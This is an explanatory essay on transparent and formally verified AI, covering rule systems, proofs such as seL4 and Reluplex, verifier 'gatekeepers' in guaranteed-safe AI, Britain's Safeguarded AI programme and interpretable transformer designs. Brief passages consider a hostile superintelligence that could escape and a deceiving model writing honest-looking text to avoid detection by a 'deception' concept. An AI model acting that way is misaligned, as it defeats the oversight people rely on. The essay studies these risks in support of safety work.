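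Language causes similar trouble. "Not bad, good" and "not good, bad" contain exactly the same words, so a model that adds up a score for each word must give them the same total. Adding scores for pairs of neighbouring words would distinguish these two phrases, but the meaning of a sentence can depend on something several pages earlier. A neural network copes better because it learns its own intermediate quantities from the raw input, which is also why its parts have no names.

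Rudin recognises that deep learning has made major gains in computer vision. For images, she suggests making a neural network more interpretable by adding a layer that compares parts of a picture with stored examples. The layers that find those parts are still opaque, so this is closer to training a network to be readable than to replacing it with a short list of rules. Her argument is about particular high-stakes decisions, and she does not claim to have found a readable substitute for general-purpose systems.

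A language model also has no single column to predict. The same model may translate a contract, write a program and answer a medical question, and each answer can be hundreds of words long. In some jobs, rule lists and additive models can be substitutes for a language model, in Sandbrink and colleagues' sense. A bank that decided on loans with an additive model rather than a language model would probably lose little accuracy, and its staff could check every curve, but the additive model could not write the letter explaining the decision.

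## Systems built from logic, programs and proofs

An additive model for loans is built to answer one question. Researchers who wanted readable systems with wider abilities often turned to logic, because a program can combine logical statements that people wrote at different times and for different purposes.

### Deriving a conclusion from rules

Suppose a hospital's prescribing system has three rules, in which d stands for any drug and p for any patient:

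1. Contains(d, amoxicillin) → Penicillin(d)
2. Penicillin(d) and Allergic(p, penicillin) → Unsafe(d, p)
3. Unsafe(d, p) and Prescribed(d, p) → Block(d, p)

The arrow means "implies". The hospital's records add three facts: co-amoxiclav contains amoxicillin, Mrs Ito is allergic to penicillin, and a doctor has prescribed her co-amoxiclav.

The program looks for a rule whose conditions match its facts, adds the conclusion to those facts, and repeats until it finds nothing new. None of the rules is specific to Mrs Ito. Rule 1 establishes that co-amoxiclav is a penicillin. Given her allergy, rule 2 then classifies the drug as unsafe for her, and given the prescription, rule 3 blocks it.

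A pharmacist who wants to know why the system reached its conclusion can read those three steps. They are the computation itself, so the explanation is faithful. If the conclusion is false, at least one of the six statements must be false, so she knows which statements to check. Galliers (1988), quoted in MIRI's 2013 post, contrasted this with ordinary computer code, in which an important property may be implicit in the whole program and impossible to trace to any part.

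Reading the rules is less useful for finding what they omit. If a nurse recorded the allergy as "rash after amoxicillin", rule 2 would never apply. Someone has to write down every such connection. Douglas Lenat began the most ambitious attempt to do this, the Cyc project, in 1984, and his team entered tens of millions of statements of common knowledge over the following decades. Each statement is readable on its own, but the system never came close to performing the range of tasks that language models now perform after learning from text.

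### Proving that a program is correct

Logic can also describe a program, which lets people prove things about it. The best-known success is seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the innermost part of an operating system and controls how other programs use the computer's memory and processor. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof that seL4's 8,700 lines of C code meet their specification, which defines what the kernel may do in response to each request. The proof covers all possible requests, in any order.

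Designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years, while proving it correct took about 20, including work on tools. The proof had some 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of C. While checking the C code, the team found 160 bugs, only 16 of which had also turned up in testing, early use and automatic code analysis.

According to *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 plan for a British research programme, verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert teams in a DARPA project. The systems under attack included a manned helicopter.

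CompCert, a verified compiler by Xavier Leroy, allows a cleaner comparison with unverified software. A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions for the processor. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues reported finding more than 325 bugs by feeding random programs to many C compilers. They found a few errors in early versions of CompCert, in parts that the proof did not cover. But in about six years of computing time they could not make its latest version produce wrong code, though they did so with every other compiler they tested.

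### Proving something about a neural network

A proof can cover a neural network too, if the network is small and someone can state the desired property in terms of its inputs and outputs. Here is a tiny network with one input x and two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, x − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

Suppose the specification says that y must never exceed 1 when x is between 0 and 3. Two cases cover every value of x. If x is at most 1, then h₂ is zero and y equals x, which is at most 1. If x is more than 1, then y equals 2 − x, which is less than 1. The method works because each unit is either off (its output is zero) or on, and once we know which units are on, the network's output is a simple sum.

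The difficulty with this kind of reasoning is the number of cases. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues applied it to experimental networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The 45 small networks took up less than three megabytes and could replace the original design's table of more than two gigabytes. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Each has 300 hidden units that can be on or off, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations.

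Their program, Reluplex, avoids most of these combinations by splitting into cases only when it needs to. It proved, for example, that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the networks tested never give "clear of conflict" as their preferred advice. It also found a fault in one network. When the other aircraft was far above or below and the previous advice had been a weak left turn, the network was supposed to repeat that advice or report that the way was clear, but Reluplex found an input for which it did neither.

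These proofs did not make the networks more transparent, because they did not reveal what the 300 units stood for. Formal verification can therefore provide some of the assurance people want from transparency while the system remains a black box.

Each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 adjustable numbers. Later programs, such as α,β-CROWN, have proved claims about image-recognition networks with millions, but mostly narrower claims, such as that tiny changes to a particular photograph will not change its label. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion, about 13 million times as many as an ACAS Xu network. Katz and colleagues proved that the general verification problem is NP-complete, so larger computers alone are unlikely to make such proofs possible for networks the size of GPT-3.

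A language model also presents a problem unrelated to its size. "Straight ahead and approaching" can be written as a range of values for a few of the network's inputs, but nobody knows how to write "a request that would help someone make a weapon" as any range of values.

### What a proof takes for granted

Fox warned of this difficulty in 1993, writing that a proof is only as good as the specifier's foresight. Designers of a closed system can at least hope to know everything that affects its performance, he wrote. But every real system is open to some degree, because unpredictable things happen around it, such as users' mistakes, corrupted data and faulty connections with other systems. He noted that hazard analysis and testing depend on the same foresight.

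The later successes support his view. Klein and colleagues assumed that the processor worked as documented. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in common processors that could let one program read another's secrets even if the operating system's code was correct. The ACAS Xu proofs cover how the system turns five input numbers into advice, so they do not protect against a sensor that supplies the wrong numbers.

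A verified model can differ from the real network even in its arithmetic. In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that some verification programs treated a network's calculations as exact, although the real network rounded its results. They built inputs that caused errors in networks these programs had certified as robust. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) accordingly asks anyone who offers a proof as evidence of safety to show that the verified model corresponds to the system that was built.

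Proofs are still useful because people only have to doubt a list of assumptions, which they can examine one at a time, rather than every line of the code. But the list becomes longer and harder to complete as a system does more in the outside world.

### Starting again on other foundations

Some researchers hoped to build advanced AI that people could understand from the start. Muehlhauser defended the idea in a 2013 discussion recorded in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*. He expected the easiest route to general AI to be "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", but thought a system designed for safety would look very different, as autopilot software differs from ordinary programs. His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could make a powerful system "built of arbitrary stuff" safe afterwards.

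Amodei was sceptical, and asked why an AI would be dangerous merely because it recognised objects with a module nobody could read. Yudkowsky largely conceded this. He was content with statistical learning for perception, and worried mainly about opaque parts that choose actions or rewrite the system's own code. Jacob Steinhardt said that the more technical work people do on safety, the later in development they can add it. Building safety in from the beginning needs the least technical work, but requires persuading developers to change their methods. Engineers of Mars rovers prove some properties and test others, but Steinhardt thought this approach would not carry over to more complicated settings, because in space "there's not that much stuff."

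Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the leading AI textbook, has made the best-known case for building AI from components with clear meanings. Developers would show that the resulting system is safe before releasing it, much as an aircraft manufacturer must. Russell calls this making safe AI. He contrasts it with making AI safe, in which companies train a system nobody understands and then try to suppress its bad behaviour.

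Russell helped to build one such system, a program for detecting nuclear tests from the readings of seismic stations around the world, which he, Nimar Arora and colleagues described in 2010. It contains an explicit probabilistic model of where earthquakes and explosions occur, how their waves travel and how stations detect them, and it calculates which events best explain the readings. It was more accurate than the software then in use and found some events that human analysts had missed. The transparent method was more capable here partly because geologists already knew a great deal about seismic waves, whereas no comparable theory exists for most of what people ask a language model to do.

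#### The search of 2018 to 2020

MIRI tried to find a general alternative. In its 2018 research update, Nate Soares, Muehlhauser's successor as executive director, said that one aim was to find new low-level foundations for optimisation, designed from the start to be transparent and easy to align with human intentions. These would replace the training procedure used for neural networks. He did not expect them to be as fast as machine learning or to need as little computing power, but they had to be as broadly applicable. MIRI kept most of the work private.

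At the end of 2020 it announced that this research had largely failed, meaning that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope to keep it as the main effort. That is discouraging, since few people were more motivated to make it work. But a small group tried it for about three years, and the programme was unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether the goal is impossible or the group had the wrong ideas.

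In 2023, the London company Conjecture proposed a compromise called cognitive emulation. The system would reason in human-like steps, using language models for small, bounded tasks within a structure that people could follow. Users would then know roughly what it could do and where it would fail, as they do with a human colleague. The proposal described a goal but included no working system. By December 2024, Conjecture was calling the idea "cognitive software", and a roadmap from that month still presented most of it as future work.

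#### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, offered a general explanation for such disappointments in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that over 70 years the most effective AI methods have been general ones that can use more computing power. In chess, many researchers tried to program human understanding of the game, but the machine that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on searching through a huge number of possible moves. Go, speech recognition and computer vision developed similarly. Sutton wrote that building in human knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researchers, but progress then stalls, and methods based on search or learning overtake the hand-built ones as computers become cheaper.

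If Sutton is right, hand-built transparent systems will fall further behind in capability over time. The history of Cyc and the rise of language models both fit his argument. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that people still design a great deal into successful networks, including the structure that lets an image network recognise an object anywhere in a picture. Sutton was also explaining which methods become most capable, and a less capable method may still be the better choice where mistakes are deadly. But Muehlhauser's proposal depends on developers adopting transparent methods for the most capable systems, so Sutton's argument is a serious obstacle to it.

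Sutton objects to writing knowledge by hand. His objection applies less to logic itself, because searching for a proof is the sort of task that benefits from more computing power.

### Proving the actions of an opaque AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Russell and colleagues, proposes a design that accepts the bitter lesson. The AI can be an opaque neural network, but its actions must pass a check with three components:

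- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, in a form that others can check

For example, an AI might control the outflow from a tank that can hold 100 cubic metres of water and now contains 80. According to the world model, up to 22 cubic metres could flow in during the next hour, and the specification forbids an overflow. If the AI proposes to release 5, the level will be at most 80 + 22 − 5 = 97, and the verifier approves. If it proposes to release nothing, the level could reach 102, and the verifier refuses. The verifier's decision does not depend on how the AI chose either number. But if a storm brings 30 cubic metres, more than the world model allows for, releasing 5 will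 still let the level reach 105 and the tank will overflow, even though the proof contains no mistake.

Yudkowsky anticipated part of this design in 2013, when he said that it doesn't matter what produces a proof as long as the producer is not a hostile superintelligence that could escape. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also allows weaker versions of the design and grades each component by strength. Verifiers, for example, range from ordinary testing to full proof.

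In this design, the world model and the specification need to be transparent, rather than the AI. A tank can be modelled with one line of arithmetic, but an AI that gives medical advice would need a model of how patients respond to treatment and to being told about it. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a critical essay, points out that the proposal goes far beyond the calculations structural engineers make for bridges. A commenter replied that people should design systems so that their safety can be proved, instead of trying to prove things about existing systems. That is a good answer for a firewall or a power controller, whose designers can limit what it does, but a weaker one for a general assistant, which people value because it has few limits.

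In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed a related system, Scientist AI, which would have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. Developers could ask it how likely another AI's proposed action was to cause harm, and block the action if the probability was too high. The system would not need a hand-written world model. However, its estimates would come from neural networks, so the theories would be easier to inspect than the process that found and weighed them. The paper set out a research plan, and Bengio started a nonprofit, LawZero, to pursue it.

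### What Britain's programme changed

Safeguarded AI is a large public test of these ideas. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began it in mid-2024 and plans to finish at the end of 2027. Its budget is £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA originally divided it into three parts: a language and platform for world models and proofs, machine learning to help experts build the models and train verifiable systems, and applications in places such as energy networks. ARIA hoped to show that powerful AI could be useful when a "gatekeeper" let through only actions with a safety guarantee.

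ARIA planned to give £18 million, nearly a third of the budget, to a single nonprofit for the machine learning work. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 Programme Solicitation Call* scheduled this to start at the beginning of 2026, but Dalrymple, then the programme's director, cancelled it shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that the latest models had exceeded his expectations and that he now expected many of the necessary abilities to "come online soon by default". The £18 million went to the platform instead.

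ARIA also dropped a planned call for projects in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. It said events had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper does not protect against people who can run the same model without it. By May 2026 Ammann, who had taken over as director, considered timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely and made the resilience of society's infrastructure the main goal.

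By late 2026, ARIA was inviting teams to apply at any time to a newer version of its *Safeguarded AI* programme. Teams would build security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week stages, and a separate team would attack each result. ARIA had not yet announced the winners of the previous call. The programme still funds formal verification, but it has largely stopped trying to show developers a safer way to deploy their most powerful models. Its directors lost confidence in adoption, one of the four steps by which funding lowers risk.

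### When AI writes the programs and the proofs

Proofs now take less human effort to write, which strengthens one part of the case for them. In 2020 a careers guide quoted in *High Impact Careers in Formal Verification* called proof assistants, the programs that help people write and check proofs, "not very highly developed". Language models can now do much of the writing. Fonseca reports in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that the company Harmonic announced its AI agent Aristotle had fixed bugs in a C library for arithmetic with very large numbers and proved a faster version equivalent to the original. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that ranks formal verification ninth in importance, suggests that coding agents could make it practical to verify infrastructure that was previously too expensive to verify.

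There is also much more code to verify. Ammann mentions a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, working on its own, rewrote a 16,000-line program for biologists, which would take human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. At the rate of the seL4 project, proving a program of that length correct by hand would take about 37 person-years, and Ammann notes that the effort has historically scaled poorly with program size.

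People don't need to trust the AI that writes a proof, because a small program can check every step. Checking is routine, even though finding the proof may take a huge search. Dalrymple also sees an advantage in training, because an AI can pass a set of tests by handling only the cases in them, whereas a proof has to cover every case.

The specification has to be readable, though the proofs may be unreadable with little harm for this purpose. Suppose someone asks an AI for a sorting program with a proof that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification, since an empty list contains nothing out of order. The specification also has to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input. Most people would spot this omission in a single line, but the main specification of seL4 had about 4,900 lines, more than half as many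 as the code.

Ammann expects that as AI takes over writing the proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Her programme is funding tools that show reviewers counterexamples and hidden assumptions. If an AI also drafts the specification, reviewers will have to find omissions in text they did not write. Ammann leaves open how far AI can speed up the work if models become less reliable or harder to steer.

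Making proofs easier to produce mostly strengthens the software around a neural network, such as the code that confines an AI agent to its own part of a computer. *AI Security Priorities* argues that even securing only the parts people can define formally would leave an agent far fewer ways to exploit a system. This improves safety, but the agent itself remains opaque.

An AI would have to turn what the network has learned into a program to replace the network itself. In 2024 Eric Michaud, Max Tegmark and colleagues tried to automate this with small networks that had learned tasks such as adding binary numbers, and recovered working Python code for 32 of 62 tasks. People can read and test such code, and perhaps prove it correct. But all 62 tasks had short, exact solutions, and nobody knows whether a language model's abilities can fit into a program that a person could read.

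## Neural networks trained to be readable

Researchers can make a neural network readable by turning it into a program after training, or by changing the training so that the network's parts have meanings people can recognise. Muehlhauser's proposal covered both methods. Researchers have now tried the second on language models and measured how much capability the models lose.

The designs they have tested modify the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token. Each layer reads these lists and adds something to them. Attention layers use several parallel units, called heads, to carry information from one token's list to another's. Feed-forward layers process each token's list separately. After the last layer, the network turns a list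 into a score for every token that might come next.

Researchers usually measure capability during training by the loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss is better. A loss of 2.42 corresponds to a typical probability of about 9%.

### Removing most of the connections

One suspected cause of opacity is that an ordinary, or dense, network spreads each concept over many units and uses each unit for many concepts. A team at OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to prevent this by giving each unit only a few connections. After every small adjustment during training, their procedure sets all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero. It begins with all the weights in use and tightens the limit over the first half of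 training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 survives. (Sparse autoencoders, by contrast, leave the network's own weights alone.)

The researchers trained these models on Python code and gave them 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a program. For each task, they used a search to remove as much of the network as possible while keeping the loss on the task at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They replaced the output of each removed part with its average output. The remaining parts formed a circuit, a small part of the network that is enough to produce the behaviour. Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in dense models with the same loss on general training text. The circuits were also necessary for the tasks, since performance fell sharply when the researchers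 disabled only the circuit.

#### Two circuits

Python programmers can begin a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark, but they must end it with the same kind. One sparse model does this as follows:

1. In the first feed-forward layer, a "quote detector" is active on an opening mark of either kind. A "quote type" unit is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
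2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the quote detector to locate the opening mark, and carries the value of the quote type unit forward to the end of the text.
3. A positive value raises the score of a double mark, and a negative value raises the score of a single one.

The whole circuit has 12 parts and nine connections, and Gao and colleagues could draw all of it in one diagram.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, and closes two brackets if the average is high enough. Anyone who understands this can predict a mistake. Two open brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02, so the model should fail to close both brackets when a nested list is very long. It did fail, even with the whole network running. The researchers also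 made it close two brackets on a simple list by putting unmatched brackets in a comment beforehand. Dense models of similar ability also failed on the long lists.

This is good evidence that they had read the circuit correctly, because their explanation predicted behaviour they had not used in developing it. By inspecting the circuit, they also found a fault that short test cases would have missed, and they learned something about unreadable models from a readable one.

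But the researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand, choosing tasks that looked simple, and each circuit took one person about a day. The main parts of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, few enough that someone might have found the circuit without knowing which task to look for. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283, and parts omitted from the simplified description have another 1,217.

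The test for circuits, which replaces the output of each supposedly irrelevant part with an average, is also more lenient than it could be. A stricter test, causal scrubbing, replaces that output with values from other, randomly chosen text. It also swaps values that the explanation treats as equivalent and checks that nothing changes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass this test, so the circuits are only partly faithful, even though the network was designed to be readable.

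#### What most of the surviving weights do

A circuit describes what some weights do in one task, but the same weights may do other things in other tasks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim asked in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) whether a single weight has one describable role across all kinds of text. They were able to study one of the OpenAI models because the team had published its weights.

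The researchers removed one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then proposed up to 100 rules for when the weight matters, such as "the previous token is a quotation mark and the current token consists of letters". To test a rule, they put the weight back only where the rule applied. The rule passed if this recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, putting the weight back everywhere else recovered no more than 25%, and the rule applied to at most half of the text. They repeated the test on ten samples of new text and counted a weight as robustly interpretable only if its average score was reliably high.

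| Model | Robustly interpretable weights |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, trained on code | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense general model | 0.4% |

The two models trained on stories have the same architecture, so the difference between them is the clearest sign that sparsity helps. The figures exclude weights that are exactly zero. Among the weights that mattered most to the sparse models' predictions, about a quarter passed.

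On the text that the language model had used to write the rules, 12% of the weights in Pythia-70m seemed interpretable, 30 times the share that passed the strict test. An explanation that fits the examples used to write it may therefore mean very little. The abstract's range of 12% to 31% for sparse models is also higher than the strict test supports. Even in the best model, 85% of the sampled weights had no short description that passed the strict test, and a rule for when a weight matters does not explain what the weight contributes.

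#### The price of sparsity

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. This is partly because AI chips get their speed from multiplying large, solid blocks of numbers, which scattered weights do not form. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second on dense blocks but only about 60 trillion on other calculations. Gao and colleagues expect better software and training methods to make sparse models more efficient, but they think that even a chip designed for sparse networks could not match one designed for dense networks, because it would need room for wiring between arbitrary points.

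The researchers also could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, whereas GPT-3 has 175 billion weights. Within the range they tested, when they enlarged a network but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, it became both more capable and easier to interpret. They hope to build readable models as capable as GPT-3, but consider it infeasible to train a readable frontier model this way.

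They therefore also tried to use sparse models to study dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" at each layer that translate one model's internal numbers into the other's. Researchers can find a meaningful part in the sparse model, alter it, and use the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. When they used this method to switch the quote type from double to single, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar change to a unit that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Both models had only four layers.

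Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow range of text, such as text related to deception, so that it would not have to reproduce everything a frontier model can do. Developers could then use the sparse model as an inspection tool and go on using the dense model.

### Passing predictions through named concepts

A network with a concept bottleneck first scores a list of named concepts, then computes its answer from those scores. A program that identifies birds might first estimate beak shape and wing colour, then choose a species by adding up weighted scores. Researchers first used such bottlenecks for classification, where a short list of concepts can be enough. A language model has to write about almost anything, so it needs a far longer list and a way to handle information the list leaves out.

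The company Guide Labs built a language model of this kind, called Steerling-8B, with about 8 billion adjustable numbers. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explain how it works. An ordinary transformer produces a list of numbers, h, for each token. Before the final step, an added layer splits h into three parts:

h = k + u + e

- k is the part that comes from named concepts. Each concept has its own fixed list of numbers, which the layer multiplies by how active the concept is. It then adds up the results.
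- u is the same kind of sum for roughly 100,000 concepts that the model learns for itself and that have no names.
- e is whatever remains.

The score of a possible token y is then

score(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + e·W_y

W_y is the list of weights for that token, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. Since every step is addition or multiplication, the score splits exactly into a contribution from each concept.

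Suppose the model is completing "She put the bread in the", and the score of "oven" is 4.0. The concept "baking" might contribute 2.7, "kitchens" 0.5, unnamed concepts 0.6 and the remainder 0.2. Removing only the contribution from "baking" would lower the score to exactly 1.3. The model adds these same numbers to get the score, so no separate explanation is necessary.

However, the three parts would add up to h even if the concepts were useless or someone had labelled "baking" as "astronomy", because the layer computes e by subtracting k and u from h. How informative the split is depends on how much passes through the named concepts and whether their names are right.

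#### Building the list of concepts

Madsen and colleagues found no existing list of concepts that was broad enough, so they built one automatically. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had a language model tag each passage with words or phrases, which produced about 14 million different tags. They grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded about 17,000 that were incoherent, had the language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. The final library has 33,732 concepts, of which 38% belong to science and 15% to technology.

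They then trained a smaller model to assign these concepts to about 11 billion passages, which became Steerling-8B's training text. Training penalises the concept layer when its named concepts do not match the labels. Other penalties encourage the unnamed concepts to capture only what the named ones miss. Training also switches off the remainder at random, so that the model learns not to depend on it.

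#### How much bypasses the names

In Steerling-8B, named and unnamed concepts together account for 87.6% of the size of the contributions to a prediction. The other 12.4% comes from the remainder, which bypasses the concepts. The 87.6% includes unnamed concepts and does not separate them from named ones, so the share of a prediction that people can read by name is smaller, perhaps much smaller.

The developers tried removing the remainder in a smaller model, so that everything had to pass through the concepts, but this reduced capability enough that they kept the remainder. The concept layer therefore reduces capability only slightly in part because some of the prediction can bypass it.

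#### Does the cost grow with size?

To measure the cost, Madsen and colleagues trained ordinary transformers and transformers with concept layers, using amounts of computation that differed by up to a factor of about a thousand. They did the same with diffusion language models, which learn by filling in hidden tokens. Steerling-8B is of this second kind. (One advantage is that people can hide a word in the input and see how the output changes, without giving the model a kind of input it has never met.)

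The developers describe the concept layer's performance penalty as a small, fixed offset in scaling that does not grow with model size. In their ordinary transformers, loss fell in proportion to C^(−0.060), where C is the amount of computation. With the concept layer, the exponent was −0.070. For diffusion models, the exponent was −0.053 without the layer and −0.072 with it. The models with concepts therefore improved slightly faster as computation increased, and their disadvantage shrank over the range tested.

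Models with concepts probably improve faster with size in large part because the smallest ones start out badly. The concept library is the same size in every model, so it makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million adjustable numbers but only 4% of Steerling-8B. The smallest models are therefore mostly library, and they improve quickly as the rest of the network grows. If the fitted curves held at any size, models with concepts would eventually beat ordinary ones by a wide margin, but this seems more likely to reflect the small models' handicap than a real advantage. The results are good evidence against a penalty that grows rapidly with model size, but weaker evidence about exactly how large the penalty would be in a very large model.

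The developers also used the smaller models to predict Steerling-8B's loss. They predicted 2.61 and measured 2.72, so the curve was a useful guide but slightly optimistic. Extrapolating to a frontier model would be a much larger step, since Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took more than 250 times as much computation in 2023 as Steerling-8B did. The concept layer would make up less than 1% of such a model if the number of concepts stayed the same, but a more knowledgeable model might need more of them.

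On standard tests, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average score of openly available models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the concept layer, because the models also differ in training data and in whether they use diffusion. The developers also mistakenly hid too many tokens late in the main training run, and performance on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. They corrected this in a shorter second stage of training, but the gap might have been smaller without such mistakes.

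All these figures come from the company that built the model, and it is unclear whether anyone else has replicated them. The most useful replication would be to train two large models on the same data, one with the concept layer and one without, and have outsiders test both.

### Whether a concept means what its label says

A label can be wrong in several ways. The words in the library may not describe anything people recognise, the smaller model may assign the labels to the wrong passages, or Steerling-8B may learn something different from what the label describes.

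The developers checked the library with a small study. They chose 100 concepts and showed people only the words that were unusually common in passages with each label. People found a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses and judged the words incoherent in 17%. In a second stage, eight people rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing who or what had written them. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. Names taken from similar but different concepts averaged 2.72 or less. The automatic names were therefore at least as good as the human ones, although the study covered only a tiny part of the library.

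The labels on individual passages look less reliable. A language model rated their relevance to passages not used in training, giving an average of 2.94 out of 5. The developers counted a rating of 2 or higher as a success, where 2 means the concept was at least minimally present.

For Steerling-8B itself, they looked at which tokens each concept makes more likely and asked a language model to rate how well those tokens fitted the concept's label. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5. This is encouraging, because nothing in the training directly required the tokens to match the label. But the test covers only a concept's effect on word choice. A concept may still carry information that its label does not mention, a problem called concept leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. Switching it off would remove more than sports,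 and someone checking whether the model uses gender in its decisions might not notice that it does.

Another check is to turn a concept up and see whether the model writes about it. The developers did this with 72 random concepts in a version from late in the main training run, and a language model scored the results from 0 to 2. Turning up the concept gave an average score of 1.07 for how strongly it appeared, compared with 0.91 for asking for it in the prompt. But the writing was much worse, scoring 0.97 for quality compared with 1.59. About a third of the less common concepts never became active, however far the researchers turned them up. The second stage of training included practice with this kind of intervention, partly to deal with these problems.

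A more basic difficulty for safety is that the labels describe what a passage is about. A concept called "deception" would be trained on passages in which deception appears, such as crime novels and articles about fraud. A model that was deceiving its user would try to write text that looked honest, so the concept might not activate. Only eight of the 33,732 labels belong to the category that the developers call relevant to alignment, and a separate test, perhaps with planted flaws, would be needed to show whether any of them reveals what a model is trying to do.

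In the sparse models, people named each part after training, based on what it did, so they could correct a wrong name. They still found that some parts had the expected meaning only in the task being studied and did other things elsewhere. The bracket circuit is more convincing than any rating of a label, because the researchers used their explanation to make a prediction that could have failed.

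### Separating the streams of information

The Dual-Stream Transformer makes a different part of the network easier to follow. In an ordinary transformer, attention and feed-forward layers all add their results to the same list of numbers, so it is hard to tell afterwards which layer contributed what. Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, split the list into two:

x = x_t + x_e

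Only attention layers may write to x_t, the token stream, which begins as a representation of the words. Only feed-forward layers may write to x_e, the context stream, which begins at zero. Both kinds of layer can read the two streams combined. In a stricter variant, the token stream stays fixed at its starting value, so people can see which original words each attention head draws on.

The design also limits how attention heads exchange information. In the strictest version, heads cannot mix their results within a layer. In the version that Kerce and Fox recommend, each pair of heads has a single number that sets how much passes from one to the other. With six heads, that makes a table of 36 numbers, which a person can easily read, instead of the 266,256 in the dense version.

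They measured the cost in small models of about 29 million adjustable numbers, trained on school materials:

| Version | Loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Dense mixing | 2.42 | None |
| Recommended: one number per pair of heads | 2.48 | 2.5% |
| Separate attention heads, dense feed-forward layers | 2.50 | 3.3% |
| Strictest: everything separate | 2.62 | 7.9% |

The strictest version lowers the typical probability given to the correct token from about 8.9% to 7.3%, and the recommended version lowers it to 8.4%. All four versions already have separate streams, so the table doesn't show the effect of splitting them. In another experiment, splitting the streams raised the loss by about 3%. The recommended design may therefore raise the loss by nearer 6% in total, though nobody measured this in a single comparison. Freezing the token stream did not raise the loss any further.

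The streams carry different information. Removing the token stream from a trained model raised its loss by 36%, and removing the context stream raised it by 9.5%. The design shows which heads information travels through, but people would still need other tools to work out what that information means.

The percentages are also somewhat uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, Kerce and Fox report a loss of 2.84, rather than 2.48, for what appears to be almost the same recommended model with the same training. That difference is larger than any of the increases in loss they measured.

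### What the costs imply for frontier systems

| Design | Size tested | What people can read | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformer | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Complete circuits for simple tasks | 100 to 1,000 times the computation |
| Concept layer | 8 billion adjustable numbers | How named concepts affect the choice of each token | About 10% below the average score of peers that used 2 to 16 times the computation |
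| Dual-Stream, recommended | 29 million adjustable numbers | Which heads exchange information | 2.5% higher loss, plus about 3% for splitting the streams |
| Dual-Stream, strictest | 29 million adjustable numbers | The same, with heads fully separate | 7.9% higher loss, plus about 3% for splitting the streams |

An increase in loss of a few per cent may matter, because the loss of ordinary transformers in the Guide Labs experiments fell slowly with extra computation. At that rate, making up for a 2.5% increase would take about 1.5 times as much computation, and making up for 7.9% would take between three and four times as much. These conversions are rough because the two groups used different data and models of different sizes. On these estimates, a company might accept the higher loss of the recommended Dual-Stream design if customers or regulators wanted it, but would probably find the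 strictest version hard to justify in a close race.

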